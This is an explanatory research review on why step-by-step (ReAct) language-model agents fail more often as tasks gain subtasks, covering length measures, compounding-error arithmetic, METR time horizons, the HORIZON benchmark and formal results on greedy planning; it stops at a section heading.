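# Why ReAct-style language-model agents fail more often as subtasks multiply, and whether explicit planning helps

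## ReAct agents, subtasks and explicit plans

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software, called the harness, that turns some of the model's text into actions in a web browser, a code repository or a simulated kitchen, and feeds the results back to the model as text. One of the simplest and most common designs is the ReAct agent, which writes a short piece of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats, with no separate plan. ReAct agents fail more often when a task has more subtasks. Researchers disagree about why, and therefore about how to fix it. The obvious fix is to have the agent plan first, but experiments that test this are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "long" and "plan" in several different senses.

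### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two mostly separate lines of work. Some models had reasoned in words towards an answer without consulting any outside source, while others had issued actions with little or no reasoning between them.

At step t, an agent chooses its next action based on a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains all its observations and actions so far. The environment accepts a fixed set of actions, A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action drawn from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is added to the context so that the model can use it when choosing later actions.

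The team put a few worked examples written by people into the prompt of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, without training it for household tasks. One of these examples, from the text game ALFWorld, illustrates the loop briefly. In ALFWorld, a simulated household robot receives a goal and types commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look.

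The goal is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The opening description names the furniture, including thirteen cabinets, a fridge and a sink, but not what any of it holds. In its first thought, the agent splits the goal into steps: find and take a lettuce, clean it at the sink, and put it on the table. In its second, it lists likely places and decides to check them one by one, starting with the fridge. Its first action is to go to the fridge, and the resulting observation is that the fridge is closed. The agent opens it and sees a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It then goes to the dining table, where the observation lists sixteen objects, one of them a lettuce. In its third thought, the agent notes that it has found a lettuce and should take it next. It takes the lettuce, notes in a fourth thought that the sink comes next, goes there and cleans the lettuce. In its fifth thought, it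 notes that the table comes next, then goes back and puts the lettuce down. The whole run has eight actions and five thoughts.

The first of those thoughts is already a plan of sorts, and Yao and colleagues say that reasoning lets the model create and adjust high-level plans as it acts. A ReAct agent can therefore plan, but it lacks an explicit plan, which is a stated set of steps or subgoals produced before the actions it covers and kept separate from the thoughts the agent writes as it acts.

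### What a subtask adds

A subtask is a part of a task with its own checkable result, usually needing several actions. The lettuce task has three: the agent holds the lettuce, the lettuce is clean, and the lettuce is on the table. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) scores partial success similarly. For "put a hot potato on the countertop", it gives a third of the credit for each of three conditions: the agent heated something, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop.

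Suppose the goal is to put a clean lettuce, a clean apple and a clean fork on the table, and each starts in a different place. An agent that knew where everything was would need six actions for each object (go to it, take it, go to the sink, clean it, go to the table, put it down), or eighteen in all. It cannot save trips by carrying two things at once. In one run that Yao and colleagues print, an agent already holding a knife tries to pick up a second one, and the game returns "Nothing happens."

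Extra subtasks require more actions and also give the agent more to keep track of. If it only has to fetch a lettuce, it can forget everything else it sees. If it has to fetch three objects, including a fork, it needs to remember the fork it noticed in the sink while washing the lettuce until many steps later, after it has made many other observations. It also has to track which objects are finished and which are only washed. Finally, it has to make three searches instead of one, though a good memory would let it use what it saw in the first search to help with the later ones.

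*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. If k separate tasks need H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ actions, the combined task needs H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ + ε, where ε is the number of extra actions needed to coordinate them by switching between goals and checking that work on one has not undone another. ALFWorld includes a small example, a task type with two objects to place instead of one. The best ReAct prompt of 2022 solved 41% of those games, compared with 92% of the one-object kind.

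### Seven measures of length

Studies use at least seven criteria for calling a task long. The lettuce task and its three-object version show how much a task's length can depend on the criterion.

| Measure | What it describes | One clean lettuce | Three clean objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed (horizon) | The task | 6 | 18 |
| Actions taken | One attempt | 8 in the worked example | Differs from run to run |
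| Subtasks | The task, as someone divides it | 3 | 9 |
| Depth | The task | 6 | 6 |
| Breadth | The task | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens | One attempt | Depends on model and harness | Depends on model and harness |
| Human working time | The task, for a given person | Someone must time or estimate it | Someone must time or estimate it |

Wang and colleagues define a task's horizon as the minimum number of actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 has a horizon of eight actions, however many a particular agent takes. The horizon still depends on what the solver is assumed to know. Six actions are enough for the lettuce task only if the solver knows where the lettuce is, because a solver new to the kitchen has to search for it first.

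Actions taken can be far higher. On a task of the same type, cleaning a knife, the ReAct agent of 2022 visited six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops before it found one, and finished in sixteen actions where six would have done. (It also walked past six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any. Had the knife been in one of them, the search would have missed it.)

That run succeeded, but Yao and colleagues also gave the same game to a comparison agent that produced no thoughts. It picked up the knife, went to a countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink, which failed because it was not at the sink. It then went from countertop to countertop, repeating the same failed commands in the same order. A second comparison agent, whose thoughts could only restate the current goal, put the unwashed knife on the countertop and kept trying to put it there again. Full ReAct agents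 can loop too, and the team often saw this when the agent answered questions using Wikipedia. Shridhar and colleagues had already noticed that a failed action in ALFWorld returns no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most likely action tends to pick the same one again.

An agent that does this fifty times is still on a short task, because the knife task needs only six actions and the agent is stuck on one of them. Wang and colleagues use the same number to make this point. The fifty attempts repeat one wrong decision, so they give no evidence about whether the agent could carry out fifty different decisions that depend on each other. Anyone who sorts runs by actions taken will count this one as a failure on a long task and conclude that length causes failure, even though this run was long because the agent got stuck.

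Counting subtasks avoids that problem, but the count depends on how researchers divide the task. The three-object task has nine subtasks if washing counts separately and three if each object counts as one, so counts from different studies are rarely comparable.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a graph whose nodes are actions, such as calls to a database or search tool, and whose arrows show which actions need the results of others. Depth is the number of actions in the longest dependent chain. Breadth is the total number of actions divided by the depth, which gives the average number of branches that could run in parallel. For example, to answer whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees, one call looks up Google, two more look up Instagram and then its parent, and a fourth compares the results. The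 longest chain has three calls (Instagram, its parent and the comparison), so the depth is 3 and the breadth is 4/3.

By this definition, the three-object kitchen task is broader than the lettuce task but no deeper, even though a single robot has to work through the branches one at a time. An error in a deep chain spoils everything after it, while an error in one of several branches may spoil only that branch, though the agent has to keep track of the others as it works. Wang and colleagues use "depth" differently, for the number of nested subgoals or conditional branches, so a plain sequence of twenty dependent calls has depth 20 by the first definition and depth 1 by theirs.

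The number of tokens an agent uses, meaning the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, reflects the method more than the task. Otani and colleagues found that agents reasoning step by step used two to three times as many tokens as agents with a full plan, on the same questions and at about the same accuracy. A long task also doesn't necessarily need a long context. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) explain in *The Horizon Gap* that context length is a property of the model, and that a harness can fit a long task into a short context by summarising as it goes.

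Human working time is the easiest measure to understand, but it is the loosest guide to the number of steps. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software developers estimated that 196 of 500 programming problems would take under fifteen minutes and 45 would take over an hour. A developer may spend an hour making many small edits or finding the one line to change. The "time horizon" often cited in news about AI progress builds on this measure. It is the length of task, in human time, that an agent completes at a fixed rate such as 50%, so it describes the agent and not the task.

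### Three things called planning

The simplest way to add explicit planning is to put a plan in the prompt. A planner, usually the same model in an earlier call, writes out the steps, and the harness adds them to the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. In the kitchen example, the agent would start with a list: fetch the lettuce, wash it, put it on the table, then the apple, then the fork. Nothing forces the agent to follow the list. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "Plan+ReAct" and compares it with both plain ReAct and a stricter alternative.

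That alternative is an enforced plan, which the harness carries out by giving the model one step at a time. The model would first see only "fetch the lettuce", and would get the step involving the sink once it had the lettuce. Oota and colleagues built several versions. One makes the whole plan at the start and never changes it. Another revises the remaining steps, if necessary, after each result. In a third, a coordinating model splits the task into subgoals and passes them to separate workers.

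Replanning, or revising the remaining plan, makes planners more like ReAct agents than the names suggest. Otani and colleagues point out that an agent replanning after a failure has the same history of actions and results available as a ReAct agent would at that moment. The ReAct agent uses this history before every action, while the planner uses it only when something has gone wrong. Otani and colleagues also suggest that much of the supposed brittleness of full plans comes from experiments that gave the planner no way to recover.

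An agent with lookahead predicts what would follow from each of several candidate actions and compares the predictions before acting. Shridhar and colleagues describe the human version as imagining action sequences and scoring them "without moving a muscle." Before going to the fridge, for example, the agent would compare what it expects to find there with what it expects to find on the dining table. It can do this without writing down a plan, and a written plan doesn't show that the agent considered any alternatives. Lookahead also differs from trying several plans for real and keeping the best result, as the "search" version in the experiments of Oota and colleagues does. That method needs an environment in which the agent can start again, and an agent that breaks a plate in a real kitchen can't undo it.

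### The common test environments

Four environments recur in the experiments, and Oota and colleagues use all of them.

ALFWorld, the household game, has six task types and a standard test set of 134 games in rooms not found in its training data. A single game can have more than fifty locations.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system. It checks whether the agent achieved the goal, whatever steps it took. In one task, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, use a map to plan an efficient route between them, and update a file with the route. Later papers, such as *WebATLAS* (2025), often use WebArena-Lite, a cleaned subset of 165 tasks.

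*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has 2,350 tasks on saved pages from 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. In its original scoring, each step is scored separately with the correct earlier actions supplied, so a mistake at one step cannot cause a mistake at the next. A task still counts as solved only if every step is right.

SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 programming problems mentioned above. Developers selected them from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 real issues from twelve Python projects. For each problem, the agent must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the set increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have appeared in models' training data, so recent scores need to be interpreted with caution.

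### The dispute

There are four competing explanations for why ReAct agents fail on tasks with many subtasks. The first is that the agent does not plan ahead and takes whatever action looks right at the moment. The second is that the agent can often work out what to do, but each step carries some chance of an execution error, so failure becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. The third is limited working memory, meaning the information about the current task that the agent can actually use when it chooses its next action, which may be much less than the text in its context. The fourth is that the agent lacks knowledge of the environment, such as where things are and what the tools and rules allow. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) gave an early sign of this when it traced ReAct's success in ALFWorld to worked examples that closely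 resembled the test task.

Failed runs will not easily show which of the four explanations is right because, as Wang and colleagues stress, a single run can combine a forgotten constraint, a false assumption and accumulated errors. Giving the agent a plan is a more informative test, since the explanations predict different results. If the agent lacks planning ability, a good plan should help most on the tasks with the most subtasks. If execution is at fault, many failures will remain even with a perfect plan. A plan might also help only because it keeps a reminder in view, which would support the memory explanation. And a plan that the agent makes in an unfamiliar kitchen may send it to the wrong cupboard. The question is therefore how much an explicit plan narrows the gap between short and long tasks when the model and its budget stay the same, and whether it still does so in an unfamiliar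 environment.

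## How failure rises with the number of subtasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task, then it finishes a task of t steps with probability p^t. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would finish about 37% of its 100-step tasks. The success rate falls to a chosen level s at a length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps, so the same agent would finish half of its tasks at a length of about 69 steps.

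| Step accuracy | Success at 10 steps | Success at 50 steps | Success at 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

When an agent's accuracy per subtask, p, is already high, a small improvement lets it complete much longer tasks. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) subtasks, so halving the error rate about doubles that length.

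The same arithmetic applies to subtasks. If each takes m steps, the agent completes one with probability p^m and k of them with probability p^(mk), so doubling the number of subtasks squares the success rate and tripling the number cubes it. At 99% per-step accuracy, an agent that knew where everything was would succeed 94% of the time on the six-action lettuce task and 83% of the time on the eighteen-action version with three objects.

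Agents can recover from most real errors, however. A ReAct agent that opens the wrong cabinet can read the result and try another. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, its effective step accuracy rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors therefore performs like one that gets 99% right without repairs, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time grows from about 14 steps to 69. This formula overstates the benefit because repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong.

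Experiments in text games suggest that agents can recover from many errors. *SGG-REFLACT* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested an agent that compares its situation with a list of subgoals before each action. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, 29.9% of the agent's actions were invalid. An invalid command in these games usually only wastes a turn, and the agent still solved 50.7% of ALFWorld games and 33.6% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. If every invalid action were fatal, it would finish only 12% of six-step tasks. This comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, since failed runs tend to be longer and probably contain more than their share of invalid actions.

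### Steeper and shallower curves

On a graph with success on a logarithmic scale, p^t is a straight line. If the curve bends below that line, risk rises as tasks get longer. The agent may lose track of what it saw at the start, or spend extra steps switching between goals. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones, would bend the curve the same way. So would a fixed limit on the number of steps, because an agent with plenty of steps for two subtasks may run out during the fifth.

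A curve that stays above the line means that risk falls with length. The agent may learn its way around the kitchen during the first search and make fewer mistakes in later ones, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape without any learning. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time in half the tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. Average success is 63% at 10 steps. Assuming a single constant step accuracy would then give a prediction of about 1% at 100 steps, but the true average is 18%, almost all of it from the easy tasks. Step accuracy is constant within each task, but the average risk falls because the hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easy ones among the successes.

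Mixtures can also mislead in the other direction. If the longer tasks in a test also have harder steps, success falls faster than p^t even if length doesn't make each step more likely to fail. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to make tasks longer without making their steps harder.

### Ord's half-life, and its withdrawal

The best-known data on success and task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which measures length in human working time instead of steps. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

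Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task should struggle with a sixteen-hour one if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. He answered by applying the compounding formula to minutes instead of steps. If an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, an hour's task has the same success rate whether it is described as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces.

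Under the theory, the horizon at success rate p should be ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data in early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. Across the models, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which has to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. He did not claim that the pattern would hold beyond METR's 170 tasks, which covered software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning.

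People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would put their success rate below 1% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. A mix of skilled and less skilled people, each with their own constant risk, could also produce this curve, as a mixture of tasks would.

Ord no longer assumes that the risk is constant. Gus Hamilton refitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(λt)^k), in which λ sets the overall level of risk and k sets how the risk changes as the task goes on. Risk is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reported in February 2026 that k was significantly below 1 for every model. The models' values clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower λ but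 about the same k.

The value of k matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. At eight times that length, a constant risk gives a success rate of 0.4%, a k of 0.6 gives 9%, and the human value gives 22%, which matches people's measured success rate at twelve hours. A lower k also predicts more failures on short tasks. To be 99% reliable, an agent with constant risk would have to keep to tasks about 1/70 as long as its 50% horizon, compared with about 1/1,200 if k is 0.6. The last figure is uncertain because METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which is right at that level of reliability.

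None of this shows that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR compares success on short tasks with success on longer ones, and doesn't measure how the risk of failure changes during a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce a k below 1 even if the risk were constant within each task, as Ord had suggested in his 2025 essay. The analysis rules out a single constant risk for all of METR's tasks, but doesn't show whether step accuracy stays constant during any one of them.

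### Minutes are not subtasks

Each extra hour of human work does not seem to add a fixed number of things that can go wrong, so a time horizon can't simply be read as a number of subtasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the related assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose close to steadily elsewhere. If every human minute added one more equally risky step, difficulty would have kept rising between 2 and 30 minutes too. Because it didn't, a jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

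Some of the mismatch arises because people and models find different tasks hard. Ord's examples are simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly but AI models could not solve, and rote mathematics, which takes people a long time and AI very little. METR's tasks also came from three collections with different typical lengths, so comparing short tasks with long ones partly means comparing different kinds of work.

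The human times are also uncertain. METR defines a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded at it, and uses an estimate when nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons have been doubling changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend over time is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

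These problems get worse as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take humans. In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the assessment added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while judgment lagged behind coding. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations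 and METR's staff considered none of them useful, a kind of failure that has little to do with the number of subtasks.

### HORIZON: lengthening tasks on purpose

Wang and colleagues tried to control length directly with a benchmark called HORIZON. They took short tasks that agents could already do and extended them in one of two ways. "Depth extension" inserts extra steps that the agent cannot skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. "Breadth extension" joins separate tasks into one. In one joined web task, the agent must find out what customers think of a brush and how much the latest cancelled and latest pending orders cost. In their main results, they plot success against the number of subtasks in each task.

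The tasks cover four domains. The web tasks come from WebArena, and the operating-system tasks, which the agent does by typing shell commands, come from AgentBench. In the database tasks, a three-component pipeline picks out the relevant tables, breaks the question into parts, and writes and corrects the query. The embodied tasks use two simulated robot arms and three coloured cubes. The models were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

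| Domain | How tasks grow | Runs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Joining separate tasks | 767 | 24.1% |
| Operating system | Inserting steps | 2,146 | 40.3% |
| Database | Inserting steps | 84 | 36.9% |
| Embodied | Joining separate tasks | 135 | 42.2% |
| All | | 3,132 | 36.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe much the same pattern in every domain. Success holds steady or falls slightly while tasks have few subtasks, then drops sharply. The drop comes after very few subtasks for web agents and later for operating-system and database agents. For robot agents, success falls steeply as soon as the task grows at all. Except among robot agents, the gap between the two models' success rates narrows after the drop because both do badly.

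A success rate that stays flat and then drops sharply would be evidence against simple compounding, because p^t falls fastest at the start, in percentage points, and then levels off. But several features of the benchmark could affect the shape of these curves.

For the web and operating-system domains, the team kept only starting tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, which is partly why the curves start near the ceiling. Some of those successes will have been lucky, so some of the early decline would have happened even if the team had rerun the same short tasks. The selection also favours GPT-5-mini over Claude at the start.

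The task sets are also nested. The set for each level contains all the tasks from the level below, plus some longer ones. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to keep the comparison controlled, but it means that each point after the first averages short and long tasks together. Imagine equal numbers of tasks at four levels, with true success rates of 90%, 90%, 20% and 20%. The nested sets would score 90%, 90%, 67% and 55%. The sudden drop would look gradual, and the success rate at the hardest level would look more than twice as high as it is. A sharp drop in a nested curve therefore implies an even sharper drop between the levels' true success rates. Nesting also doesn't remove differences in difficulty, because the added tasks are still different tasks.

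The paper reports its embodied results level by level, and each level appears to exclude the shorter tasks from earlier levels. GPT-5-mini's success rates were 92.6%, 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew, and Claude's were 96.3%, 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. These rates are consistent with nine tasks per level, each run three times. If the last level had also included the nine tasks from each earlier level, successes on the shortest tasks alone would have kept its rate above 23% for both models.

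These curves do not level off either. Success falls most at the first extension, when GPT-5-mini's success rate drops to 44% of its earlier level and Claude's drops to 27%. Each later extension leaves the agents with between 29% and 64% of their previous success rate. The first drop is far larger than their near-perfect scores on the shortest tasks would predict, but the later decline is close to ordinary compounding with a low success rate on each added part.

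But the robot agent isn't a ReAct agent. It writes out its whole sequence of movements in advance, and the simulator carries them out without giving it any feedback, so it can't notice that a cube has slipped and try again. HORIZON's steepest decline therefore comes from an agent that does all of its planning first, so the decline is poor evidence that step-by-step agents fail because they don't plan. The web and operating-system agents do act step by step, but they have limits too. In one web trace, the agent finds the cost of the cancelled order, $365.42, leaves without reporting it, and keeps returning to a page of video games until the harness stops it at 60 steps.

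### HORIZON's seven kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues also sorted failures into seven categories, drawing on earlier studies and on a method that engineers use to analyse faults.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change, or the agent misreads them | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent drops part of it | Told to use a mismatching bowl, a robot picks a matching one |
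| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong subgoals, order or action | A robot starts stacking blocks before clearing the space |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake | Every later query reuses a table that lacks a filter |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores something still in its context | After filtering for new items, it adds a refurbished one to the basket |
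| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | It invents a column that it expects every table to have |
| Memory limitation | The information has dropped out of the context | It loses figures that it saw before scrolling down |

A language model acting as a judge read the failed runs and labelled them. Its labels agreed closely with one human annotator's on 40 failures, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures as each other reached only 0.61, so people applying the same categories disagreed fairly often.

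Planning errors were the largest group in every domain. They made up 94.9% of embodied failures, 79.3% of database failures, 74.9% of web failures and 36.7% of operating-system failures. The operating-system runs were more varied, with 25.9% instruction failures, 17.3% environment failures and 15.1% memory limitation. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude had far more trouble with the environment. (The paper sometimes gives the same totals under the names of older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model names need some caution.)

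Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer, with planning and memory failures becoming dominant. Their published results don't support this, because they break the failure labels down by domain and by model, but never by length. Without separate figures for short and long tasks, planning errors could make up the same high proportion of failures in these domains at any length. The paper does describe forgetting, memory limitation and accumulated errors as typical of long tasks, but it does so when defining the categories.

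The label "planning error" covers both badly chosen subgoals and cases where the agent has a suitable plan but then takes a wrong action, such as a command with a syntax error. Many researchers would call the second kind an execution error, so a 75% share of planning errors doesn't mean that better plans would have prevented three quarters of the failures. A judge looking for the point where a run went wrong will also tend to label the original mistake and not its consequences, so mistakes could still compound even though accumulated errors make up just 0.1% of operating-system failures and appear nowhere else.

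### Two checks on the arithmetic

In ALFWorld, ReAct's 2022 success rate was 92% on tasks with one object to place and 41% on tasks with two. If the second object only added an independent subtask of the same difficulty, compounding would have lowered success to 92% squared, or about 85%. Instead, an agent that places one object 92% of the time seems to have only about a 45% chance of placing the second.

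These percentages are based on few games. The standard test set has 24 games with one object, of which the agent solved 22, and 17 with two objects, of which it solved 7. The 95% confidence interval for the two-object rate runs from about 22% to 64%, well below the 84% that compounding predicts. But the interval for the one-object rate extends down to 74%, which would give 55% when squared. The drop is probably steeper than compounding predicts, but it is unclear by how much. Moving the second object is also not quite the same task as moving the first, because the agent has to find another object of the same kind and remember which one it has already moved. The prompts differed too, since each task type had its own worked examples.

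Agents can also fail more often when subtasks overlap in time. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) tested agents in a simulated kitchen where some cooking steps take time and the agent can do other work meanwhile. A ReAct agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 47% of the tasks without such delays and 11% of those with them. The tasks with delays required the agent to keep several jobs going at once, so the drop was not due only to the number of subtasks.

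*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result for hospital paperwork. It tests agents on 135 tasks, such as requesting approval for a treatment or appealing a refused claim, using working imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. The tasks are split into 1,698 pass-or-fail subtasks, about 12.6 per task, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of its subtasks.

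Claude Opus 4.6 did best when given advice on using the websites and a structured text version of each page, passing 89.7% of subtasks and completing 51.9% of tasks. If subtasks passed or failed independently, an 89.7% pass rate over 12.6 subtasks would give a task success rate of only 25%. The gap between the actual and predicted task success rates is even wider for two agents that worked from screenshots and used their developers' own computer-control software.

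| Agent | Subtasks passed | Task success if independent | Actual task success | Failed subtasks per failed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, text version of pages | 89.7% | 25% | 51.9% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, developer's software | 78.4% | 5% | 36.3% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, developer's software | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |

(The third and last columns are estimates that treat every task as having 12.6 subtasks.)

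Tasks vary in length, which raises the expected completion rate because short tasks are easier to complete. If half had five subtasks and half had twenty, the expected rate would rise from 25% to 35%. That is still well below 51.9%, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. One oversight often fails several subtasks at once. Bedi and colleagues found that agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, and an agent that never downloads a document cannot attach it later. Some kinds of task were also much harder than others. With its developer's software, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.3% of the medical-equipment orders but only 25% of the tasks involving refused claims.

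Because failures bunch together in certain tasks, an agent's subtask success rate is a poor predictor of how often it completes whole tasks. When each model ran in its own developer's software, GPT-5.4 passed more subtasks than Claude Opus 4.6 but completed fewer tasks, because its failures were spread across more tasks.

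## The case that step-by-step agents fail for want of planning

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A push that moves a box closer to its square can also wedge it against a wall. The puzzle is then unsolvable, though the player may make many more moves before noticing. An agent that judges each push by how much closer the box gets will make this mistake even if it executes every push correctly.

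The planning explanation is that ReAct agents fail on tasks with many subtasks because each subtask changes the state from which later ones start. The agent may use up an ingredient, fill the only free pan or leave a page it will need again. Such actions rarely matter in a task with one subtask, but in a task with nine, an early one can spoil the other eight. Planning errors were the largest group of failures in every HORIZON domain, but that label also covered badly executed actions, so support for this explanation has to come from other evidence.

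### Reasoning as a greedy choice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, turned the idea into a formal argument. (HORIZON came from a different group, also led by a Wang.) They describe a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, a transition function T that gives the state each action leads to, and a reward for each move. The agent's return is its total reward over H moves. A step-by-step reasoner, on their account, gives every available action a score û(s, a) and takes the action with the highest:

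π(s) = argmaxₐ û(s, a)

This is a greedy choice. The score might measure how plausible the action seems as a next step, and it need not reflect what happens later.

Suppose an agent has to answer the question "In which country was the founder of FC Barcelona born?" It uses a knowledge graph, a database in which labelled links such as "founder" join people, places and organisations. It starts at the club, follows two links and cannot go back. A right answer earns a reward of 10, and the agent scores each link by how well its label seems to fit an answer that must be a country.

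| First link | Local score | Where it leads | Best reward on the second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.9 | Spain | 0 |
| City | 0.7 | Barcelona | 0 |
| Founder | 0.2 | Joan Gamper, born in Switzerland | 10 |

The greedy agent goes to Spain and earns nothing. Wang and colleagues' first proposition generalises this result. Whenever a score ranks one action above another, there is a task where the higher-ranked action leads to no reward and the other leads to an arbitrarily large one. The gap between the greedy agent and the best possible agent therefore has no upper limit, even in a two-move task.

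Beam search, which keeps several partial paths and ranks them by their total score so far, does not reliably fix this. With a beam of two, the agent keeps Spain and Barcelona and drops Gamper before its second move. A beam of three would keep Gamper here, but would drop it if there were one additional attractive wrong link. The second proposition states that every fixed beam width fails in some task, because the score that misled the greedy agent also decides which paths survive.

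A lookahead agent instead predicts each link's result before choosing and adds the reward available on the following move. That gives 0 for "country", 0 for "city" and 10 for "founder", so it picks "founder". By the third proposition, in some tasks every agent that relies only on local scores gets no reward, while an agent that looks one action past each candidate gets the best possible return.

Looking further ahead only postpones the problem. If the graph listed Gamper's birthplace as the town of Winterthur, and Switzerland only as Winterthur's country, the reward would arrive on the third move. Every branch would then score zero under the same lookahead, and an agent that breaks ties by local score would go to Spain again. Wang and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that counts the next k rewards, including the candidate move's own. In the worst case, it falls short of the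 best return by at least R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋, where R is the largest reward for any one move and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-move task with k = 3, the shortfall is 5R, which is all the reward available in their construction.

These are worst-case results. Each proof builds a task around a given set of action scores, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have this shape. Greedy choice, which always takes the highest-scoring action, would be optimal if each action's score equalled the total reward that would follow under the best later play. The agent in the example fails because it gives "founder" a score of only 0.2. Wang and colleagues deliberately assume no link between score and future reward, so their results leave open whether a language model's scores for next actions already reflect later consequences.

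### Forcing the first move

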